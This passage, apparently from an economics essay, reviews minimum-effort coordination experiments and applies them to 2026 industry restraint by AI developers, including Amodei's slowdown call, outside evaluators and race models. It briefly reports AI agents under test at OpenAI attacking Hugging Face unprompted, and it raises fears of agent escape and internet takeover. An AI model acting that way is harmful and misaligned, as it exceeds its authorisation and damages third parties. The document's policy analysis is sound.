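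In the first five rounds, average effort fell during the last ten seconds in every group that had any live view. In the last five rounds, this still happened in eight of the ten circle groups but in only two of the ten with a full view. Deck and Nikiforakis liken these drops to bank runs. The two full-view groups that never settled on the highest effort each seem to have had a single player who kept lowering his effort just before the end.

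Messages that players are free to ignore have the same weakness. *Coordination with Communication under Oath* argues that coordination sometimes still fails after communication because players face no real economic consequence for not acting on their messages. When the study asked players to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth before they sent messages, coordination rose by nearly 50 per cent and messages became more truthful.

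In *The effect of continuous-time cheap talk in the experimental minimum effort game*, players who could revise their messages freely before choosing, and watch everyone else's, chose higher effort than players who sent one message each. Early choices mattered here as well, since groups in which every member chose the top effort in the first two rounds went on to reach the efficient outcome.

### When every second counts towards pay

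In a continuous-time game, earnings build up as the clock runs, so a high effort that nobody follows costs money immediately, but only in proportion to how long it lasts. With Deck and Nikiforakis's payoffs, choosing 7 for ten seconds while someone else stayed at 1 would cost 10 cents, compared with 60 cents for a full round.

Leng, Friesen and colleagues (2017), in *A minimum effort coordination game experiment in continuous time*, compared a continuous-time game with one played in ordinary rounds. The continuous-time game had ten periods of sixty seconds, with efforts from 1 to 7. Players chose a starting effort for each period without seeing anyone else's and could then change it at any moment. Some groups saw every member's current effort, and others saw only the current group minimum. The researchers left out unpaid practice periods so that nobody could signal high effort without paying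 for it.

Continuous time alone did not significantly change cooperation compared with ordinary rounds, and under every condition some groups reached an effort of 7 while others stayed stuck at 1. Showing players every member's effort raised average effort in continuous time but not in ordinary rounds. The group minimum was also substantially higher with this information, but that difference was not statistically significant.

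When the screen showed only the minimum, the group could not see a single player raising their choice early, just as in the turnaround groups with the same feedback. The minimum rises only if everyone at the bottom moves up at about the same time, and players rarely managed that.

An older experiment by Berninghaus and Ehrhart suggests the opposite. According to Deck and Nikiforakis, groups were more likely to coordinate when they played more rounds of 10 seconds instead of 90, although they learned only the group's minimum effort after each round. Shorter rounds make each failed attempt cheaper, as continuous time does, but they also let everybody start again at the same moment.

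For groups whose members could all see each other's choices, Leng and colleagues' results look weaker than Deck and Nikiforakis's. One reason may be that raising effort early was free in Deck and Nikiforakis's experiment but cost money in Leng and colleagues'. Another may be that Deck and Nikiforakis's players all began each round at 1, so any increase stood out, whereas Leng and colleagues' players began from efforts they had chosen without seeing anyone else's.

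Quick reactions seem to help less in larger groups. *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment* had groups of four contribute to a public good either continuously for ten minutes or at ten points during that time. Continuous time had a weaker effect than in simpler social dilemmas, and coordination problems appeared to be widespread.

### Choices that gradually become binding

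If free revision ends in a scramble at the deadline, commitment might prevent it. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014) analysed a game in which each player gets chances to prepare an action at random moments before a deadline. Only each player's most recently prepared action counts, and nobody knows which chance will be the last.

An example with the Chapman payoffs shows why this helps. Suppose each of six players gets a chance to change their choice every ten seconds on average. If five have prepared 7 and one has prepared 1, the sixth player will switch to 7 at the next chance, because that raises their pay from 75 cents to $1.65.

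Now suppose there are two holdouts. The first to get a chance to revise knows that if he goes up, the other will follow as soon as he can. Going up breaks even if the other has a 40 per cent probability of getting at least one chance to revise before time runs out. With thirty seconds left, that probability is about 95 per cent, so the first holdout goes up. With three seconds left, it is about 26 per cent, so he stays at 1.

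The same reasoning extends to three holdouts, then four, and finally to a group in which everyone starts at 1. As long as enough time remains, each player raises his effort because he can count on the later ones to follow. This is the backward induction that applies when players move in turn, except that chance sets the order.

In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) had players communicate before a minimum-effort game while gradually committing to what they said. In theory, this leaves only the efficient outcome. In the laboratory, these players earned significantly more and came closer to the efficient outcome than players who communicated in various nonbinding ways. The study did not include a leader who moves first, so it shows that adding commitment to communication helps, but not how the procedure compares with leading by example.

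Players can also commit in small steps if they may raise their effort but not lower it. On the Chapman payoffs, going from 1 to 2 would risk 10 cents to gain 15 if everyone else did the same, and going straight to 7 would risk 60 cents to gain 90. The ratio of risk to gain is the same, but a player who climbs one level at a time finds out whether the others are following before she risks the next 10 cents. The rule would also prevent anyone from dropping out in the last seconds.

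Dorsey tried such a rule in a 1992 public goods experiment. As Deck and Nikiforakis describe it, some players could only increase their contributions as time passed, while others could also take them back. Live information generally improved cooperation, but the effect was significant only when players could not take contributions back and the group had to reach a set total for the good to be provided.

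### A strong player who can fill the gap

Dorsey's game is a threshold public good because its outcome depends on whether contributions together reach a set total. A generous member can make up for one who holds back, which is impossible in a minimum-effort game. This gives the last mover a role as well as the first.

In *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams*, Corazzini, Cotton and Longo (2025) gave this role to a "star", a member with more to contribute than the rest. They had 360 students in Venice play in fixed groups of four for twelve rounds. In each round the star had 76 tokens and the others had 48 each. Players could keep tokens, worth 2 points each, or put them into any of twelve projects. A project that collected at least 132 tokens paid every member 1 point for each token in it, plus a bonus that depended on who preferred which project. A project that fell short paid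 nothing, and the tokens were lost.

Suppose the other three have put 56 tokens into the star's favourite project before she chooses. She can complete it by adding all 76 of hers, which earns her 171 points instead of the 152 she would get by keeping them.

A threshold also allows free-riding, which the minimum-effort game does not. If the other three complete their own favourite project with 44 tokens each, a star who gives nothing earns 305 points, while the others each earn 173.

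In some groups, the three ordinary members all preferred the same project. In others, they had three equally good favourites and first had to agree on one. The table shows how often groups funded any project, with 15 groups in each cell.

| Ordinary members have | Star chooses with the others | Star chooses first | Star chooses last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared favourite | 59% | 71% | 79% |
| Three equal favourites | 48% | 76% | 63% |

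Corazzini and colleagues conclude that the star should go first when the group has no clear direction and last when it has one. They have good evidence that going at a different time from the others helps. Across all groups, success rose by 20 percentage points when the star went first and by 18 when she went last, and both gains were statistically significant. Their evidence for choosing between first and last is weaker. Where the members had three favourites, their regression estimates are a gain of 28 points for going first and 15 for going last, each with a standard error of 11 or 12 points, so chance could easily account for the difference. In the other groups, the advantage of going last was only eight points.

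The others mainly learned from the star's early choice which project to support. In groups with three favourites, her preferred project won in 60 per cent of rounds when she went first, compared with 34 per cent when everyone chose at once. This benefit carries over only partly to the minimum-effort game, where all players prefer the same equilibrium and are unsure only whether the others will play it.

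When groups with three favourites funded a project, the star gave about 61 tokens on average whether she went first or last, so she did not exploit either position.

### Compared with a single irrevocable first move

A common scale makes earnings comparable across minimum-effort experiments with different payoffs. On this scale, 0 is what a player earns by choosing the lowest effort in every round, and 100 is what each player earns if the whole group chooses the highest. The figures for Virginia and Texas depend on an estimate of the fixed sum in the payoffs.

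| Experiment | Players | Benefit-cost ratio | All choose at once, unseen | With a visible early choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent, a new leader each round | 4 | 2 | −2 | 7 (random), 17 (volunteer) |
| Chapman, live view of everyone | 6 | 2.5 | 12 | 54 |
| Virginia and Texas, fixed leader | 6 | 5 | 16 | 71 |

The live view raised earnings by 42 points, far more than the leaders at Kent did, even though the groups were larger and the ratio was only slightly better. A fixed leader with an irrevocable choice raised them by 55 points in Virginia and Texas, but effort there cost little relative to its potential return. Revisable choices therefore plausibly raise earnings more than a single irrevocable one when effort is costly, but the table can't establish this.

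Too much else differs between the Chapman experiment and the other two. The Chapman players saw everyone's final effort after each round, while players in the other two experiments saw only the group's minimum, or the minimum and their own pay. Any of the six Chapman players could also be the first to raise effort, so one cautious player could not use up the group's only first move, as a leader who chose 1 did at Kent. All six could both go first and change their minds, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

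A cleaner experiment would keep the payoffs, group size and feedback the same and vary only how players can revise their choices. In one condition, the leader would choose once, in view of the others. In a second, she could revise her choice for a minute while the followers watched and revised theirs. In a third, everyone could raise their choices but not lower them. The difference between the first condition and the other two should be largest under the harsh schedule, where a leader loses so much if the others don't follow.

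## Whether restraint by AI developers is a minimum-effort game

Players in the experiments knew their payoffs because the researchers gave them a printed table. The few companies that build the most capable AI models have no such table, though people often talk as if one careful company's example could make the others more careful. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked the whole industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to going first. The experiments help explain the replies he got only to the extent that the companies' payoffs resemble those of a minimum-effort game.

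Restraint here means making AI safer in ways that slow a company down or cost it money, such as testing for longer, tightening security or postponing a training run. It has minimum-effort payoffs if its benefit depends on the least careful developer and no developer gains by abandoning restraint while all the others maintain it.

### A small payoff table

Suppose two developers each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, the industry is safer and each gains b. Holding back costs a developer c, whatever the other does. If only one races, it takes business worth m from the other. The table uses b = 3 and c = 1 and gives each developer zero if both race. The last column is for a "best-shot" good, where one developer's safety work protects everybody, so both gain b if either does the work. In that column, "races" means not doing that work.

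| This developer | The other | Minimum-effort game (m = 0) | Small market gain (m = 1) | Prisoner's dilemma (m = 3) | Best-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| holds back | races | −1 | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| races | holds back | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| races | races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no market to win, a developer that races while the other holds back gets 0 instead of 2. With a market gain of 1 it gets 1, which is still less than 2, so both holding back remains an equilibrium. With a market gain of 3 it gets 3. Each developer then does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both hold back.

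Let p be the chance that the other developer holds back. Holding back earns p × (b − c) − (1 − p) × (c + m) on average, and racing earns p × m. Holding back is therefore the better choice when

p > (c + m) / b.

In the minimum-effort game the break-even chance was c/b, so the market gain has the same effect as an extra cost of effort. In the table the break-even chance is one third when m is 0 and two thirds when m is 1. When m is 3 it is four thirds, so no amount of trust is enough. With more than two developers, each must place more trust in each of the others, as in the larger laboratory groups.

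A visible first move has a different effect in each column. If m is 0 or 1, a developer that sees its rival hold back does best by holding back too, so the rival can safely go first. In the prisoner's dilemma the second developer races whatever the first one does, so the first one races too. In the best-shot game the first mover can leave the safety work undone and still get the benefit, because the other developer would rather do the work, which lowers its payoff by 1, than lose a benefit of 3.

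Four of the rows have names in the literature on AI policy. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that favour cooperation between developers:

- shared upside: both gain a lot if both are careful
- low exposure: a developer loses little if it is careful and the other is not
- low advantage: a developer gains little by being careless while the other is careful
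- shared downside: both lose a lot if both are careless
- high trust: each expects the other to be careful

Trust alone is enough only if m is small, because in the prisoner's dilemma a developer that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains by racing. Askell and colleagues think some developers may be wrong about m. They want to correct the belief that rivals' interests are more opposed than they are, and the habit of looking at relative gains instead of absolute ones. If developers overestimate what they would gain by racing while others hold back, accurate information could turn an apparent prisoner's dilemma into a game where one developer's restraint can lead others to follow.

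### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report, 2016 journal article), the best-known formal model of an AI race, is more pessimistic. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given level of skill and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its speed is its skill minus s, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety. A team gets 1 if it wins without disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 after a disaster, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival.

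When two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ, the trailing team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the trailing team, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The trailing team therefore overtakes if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses safety no higher than that. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Doubling the enmity raises that chance to 80 per cent. With the same lead and enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

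More teams and more enmity can make disaster more likely in this model, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other. A team that finds out it is only slightly behind knows that a small cut in safety would put it ahead.

In the minimum-effort experiments, by contrast, players usually did better when they saw more. The two results are compatible because those players saw each other's effort, while the teams in the race model see each other's capability. A developer that wants others to follow its example has to show how careful it is without showing how far ahead or behind it is.

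### Arguments for each reading

Amodei's case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) relies mostly on harms that one careless company could do to everybody. In the summer of 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The care other developers had taken would then protect no one. This is close to Hirshleifer's island, where the sea comes in over the lowest stretch of the dike.

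The comparison with a minimum-effort game is only exact if one developer accounts for nearly all of the risk. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes 9.6 per cent overall. If one of them halves its own risk, the total falls to 8.7 per cent even if the others do nothing, which is closer to a linear public good. If one of the five instead has a 20 per cent chance, the total is 26.2 per cent. It falls by 0.8 points if a careful developer halves its risk, but by 9.2 points if the careless one does. Unequal care therefore makes the payoffs more like those of a minimum-effort game, though not identical.

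Another objection is that much of the damage would fall on people outside the industry. A company that considers only its own finances has a smaller b than society does, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

Commercial pressure is the main argument for that reading. Before selling shares to the public in November, Anthropic warned investors, in a required list of business risks, that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, quotes the warning and cites Amodei's estimate that Anthropic gave up a large part of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Politicians can add to the pressure. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown with the remark that "whoever wins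 AI wins", a view that implies a very large m.

Amodei thinks that companies can also profit from restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract good staff and customers, so rivals copy them. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. In the table this would lower both c and m. The evidence is his own account, though, and he has an interest in the claim. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters. He also objects that a company trying to lead the race to set an example speeds up everyone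 else.

Amodei's essays also contain the best-shot reading. Once a company publishes a safety technique, others can use it, and a carefully built AI may be one of the best defences against a careless one. If so, one good developer could protect everybody, and it would matter less if others showed less restraint. But a published technique only helps if other developers apply it, which takes time and computing power. The research may therefore be a best-shot good while its use is still a minimum-effort or prisoner's-dilemma problem.

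The payoffs therefore depend on the kind of restraint. Keeping experimental agents from escaping is close to the minimum-effort case, since an escape can hurt everyone and a company gains little from letting one happen. Postponing a training run looks more like the prisoner's dilemma, because rivals can use the time to catch up. Admitting outside inspectors hurts a company less than a delay does, but it may reveal trade secrets. Amodei made first moves on both delays and inspections in 2026, and other companies responded to them differently.

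### First moves and replies in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it rewrote its safety policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The race model predicts this of a team with a small lead. By June, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had made a new pledge to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Such a pledge is safe to make, and if every developer made one and trusted the rest, they could all slow down together. But it doesn't commit anyone to go first, and one refusal cancels it.

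On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps. Every leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei chose this step because the evaluators could later check whether companies were keeping to any agreed pace.

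Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the industry needed to pace itself and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, the Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported that month. Trump and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips the others train on, disagreed with the call.

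Anthropic took about a month to act on its commitment. By mid-October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings, but it could require narrow redactions, which METR could criticise in public. Anthropic gave its other evaluators more limited access.

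OpenAI took about two months, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought this fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow assignments, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors had to involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee the company had not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

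Mowshowitz reached the same verdict on OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he thought the four organisations were well chosen and the work was valuable. In early December he wrote that Anthropic was not giving full employee-like access either. Both companies had found that inspectors threaten their intellectual property.

Amodei made another first move on 30 November. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next main model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security. It also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human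 ability. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), which compares the two statements, mentions no matching delay at OpenAI.

| Developer | Reply to the September call | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | made the call | METR staff inside the company; six-week training delay; 14-day waiting rule |
| OpenAI | promised to match the evaluators | four outside assessors, with narrower access than promised |
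| Google DeepMind | supported the call | Google had signed the White House accord |
| xAI | supported the call | had signed the White House accord |
| Meta | implied that no general slowdown was needed | had signed the White House accord |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia also signed the accord in the table, a voluntary agreement of 29 September on internal controls and independent audits. Joe Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. The government later set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027.

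Altman's promise is the best evidence that the first move had an effect, since it came on the same day as Amodei's and made the same unusual offer. But there is no comparison group. Altman said that OpenAI had already been discussing a slower pace for weeks, and the attack on Hugging Face had put his company under more pressure than any other. California sued OpenAI over that incident and others in the same week that OpenAI announced its assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI tied the assessors to the White House accord, and according to Mowshowitz its explanation did not mention Altman's promise. Without Amodei's essay, OpenAI might well have brought in some outside inspectors anyway, though perhaps critics would not now be judging them by whether they have employee-like access.

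The replies fit the payoffs fairly well, since OpenAI partly matched the less demanding first move and did not immediately match the more demanding one. They also fit the less flattering explanation that companies match whatever is good publicity. The UA.News comparison also came only three days after the announcement of the delay, which is very little time to postpone a training run.

### Few players of unequal strength

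Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If only those two mattered, the game would have just two players, and pairs in the laboratory usually reach the top effort when they play together repeatedly. Two may be the right number for dangers that only the very best models pose. For an attack that a model one year behind could also carry out, the group includes Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers, and it grows as the technology spreads.

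The developers are also unequal in a way that no experiment has copied. A company well ahead of its rivals can slow down at less risk, so it is the natural first mover. Amodei admits that his Race to the Top works better for a company that is ahead, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. The leaders at Kent were chosen by a draw or by being first to type a number, and those in Virginia and Texas by winning a quiz. None of them had to choose low effort to become leader.

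### Payoffs that nobody knows

Players in the laboratory were unsure only of each other, whereas developers disagree about the game itself. Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks very small. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who has to stop the car, and he reckons that Amodei's waiting rule slows it from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. On his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, the rule would add 84 days in total. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for each model, which would add 360 to 540 days over the same six generations.

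Waiting also sets a developer back more than it used to. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports METR's finding that scores on a range of tests had improved 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as before. At that rate, a six-week halt would give up as much progress as about eleven weeks at the earlier pace. Anthropic loses less than this because its smaller research projects continue during the delay. Still, if AI keeps speeding up AI research, c and m both grow, and a developer that could bear to move first this year may not be able to next year.

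A short future would make restraint harder to sustain in another way. In the table's prisoner's dilemma, developers who meet repeatedly can hold back if each expects that racing once will make the other race forever after. Racing while the other holds back earns 3 once and nothing afterwards, while holding back together earns 2 in every round. Holding back is therefore worth it if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of leading to another. A developer who thinks the first company to build a self-improving AI wins everything expects no further rounds after that, and so lacks this reason to hold back near the end.

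### Effort that outsiders can barely see

A follower at Kent could see the leader's 7 and knew that it was final. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next training run, and Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside will see when the run starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when the delay has achieved its purpose. There is some reason to believe the company, because it had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a document for investors carries legal risk.

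METR's work shows both what inspectors can add and what limits them. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A rival would probably not learn this from Anthropic's own account. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

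Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a reason for the redactions that fits the race model closely. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that full disclosure would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. He also said that this study was separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised. Inspectors who see everything but publish only a verdict could in principle solve the problem by showing rivals how careful a company is without revealing its methods. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is well placed to tell each whether the other is keeping its word. But the usefulness of its reports depends on how much access it gets, and Reuters notes that the companies choose their own evaluators.

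Other developers must also decide how much to trust a first mover with a mixed record. Before it acted alone, Anthropic had dropped one promise to pause and made another conditional on what everybody else did, and OpenAI delivered less than Altman had promised. In the stuck groups at Nottingham, players became less willing to follow with each failure they saw. The companies' record is better than that, because each promise led to something, and the November delay is a bigger sacrifice than the September evaluators. Anthropic can extend or end the delay, as players at Chapman could revise their choices, but it can't recover the weeks already lost.

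### Talk and law

Developers can tell each other much more than players who see only a number. Amodei could explain his reasons at length, and in the turnaround game leaders who wrote messages lifted stuck groups. How much such talk helps depends on m. Duffy and Feltovich found announcements a better guide than past choices in the stag hunt but a worse one in the prisoner's dilemma. A rival that suspects it is in a prisoner's dilemma should therefore look at what Anthropic has delayed and pay little attention to its essays. Companies are also not entirely free to talk. Amodei says some useful agreements on pace are legally difficult and would need government support.

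An outside authority can change the payoffs, which no first mover can do. Suppose a law makes any developer that races pay a penalty f. To choose restraint, a developer then needs the other to show restraint with a probability of only (c + m − f) / b. In the prisoner's dilemma of the table, a penalty of 2 lowers this threshold from 4/3, which no probability can reach, to 2/3. A visible example can then work again, although the penalty is less than the market gain of 3. Neither the example nor the penalty would be enough alone. A penalty above 4 would make restraint the better choice whatever the others did, so nobody would need to lead.

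Amodei now wants such a law because he doubts that voluntary measures will get everyone to take part. Anthropic's own steps, which he calls a demonstration of its belief in the principles he proposes, would then help show lawmakers that the rules are workable. The White House accord has no penalty so far, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering making it binding. California's lawsuit may be closer to a real f, at least for a company whose agents have already caused harm.

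An American penalty would not reach developers in China. Amodei proposes seeking cooperation with them on safety while restricting their access to advanced chips, which would leave fewer players near the frontier. Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. A developer that sees the call for restraint this way has little reason to follow a rival that moves first.
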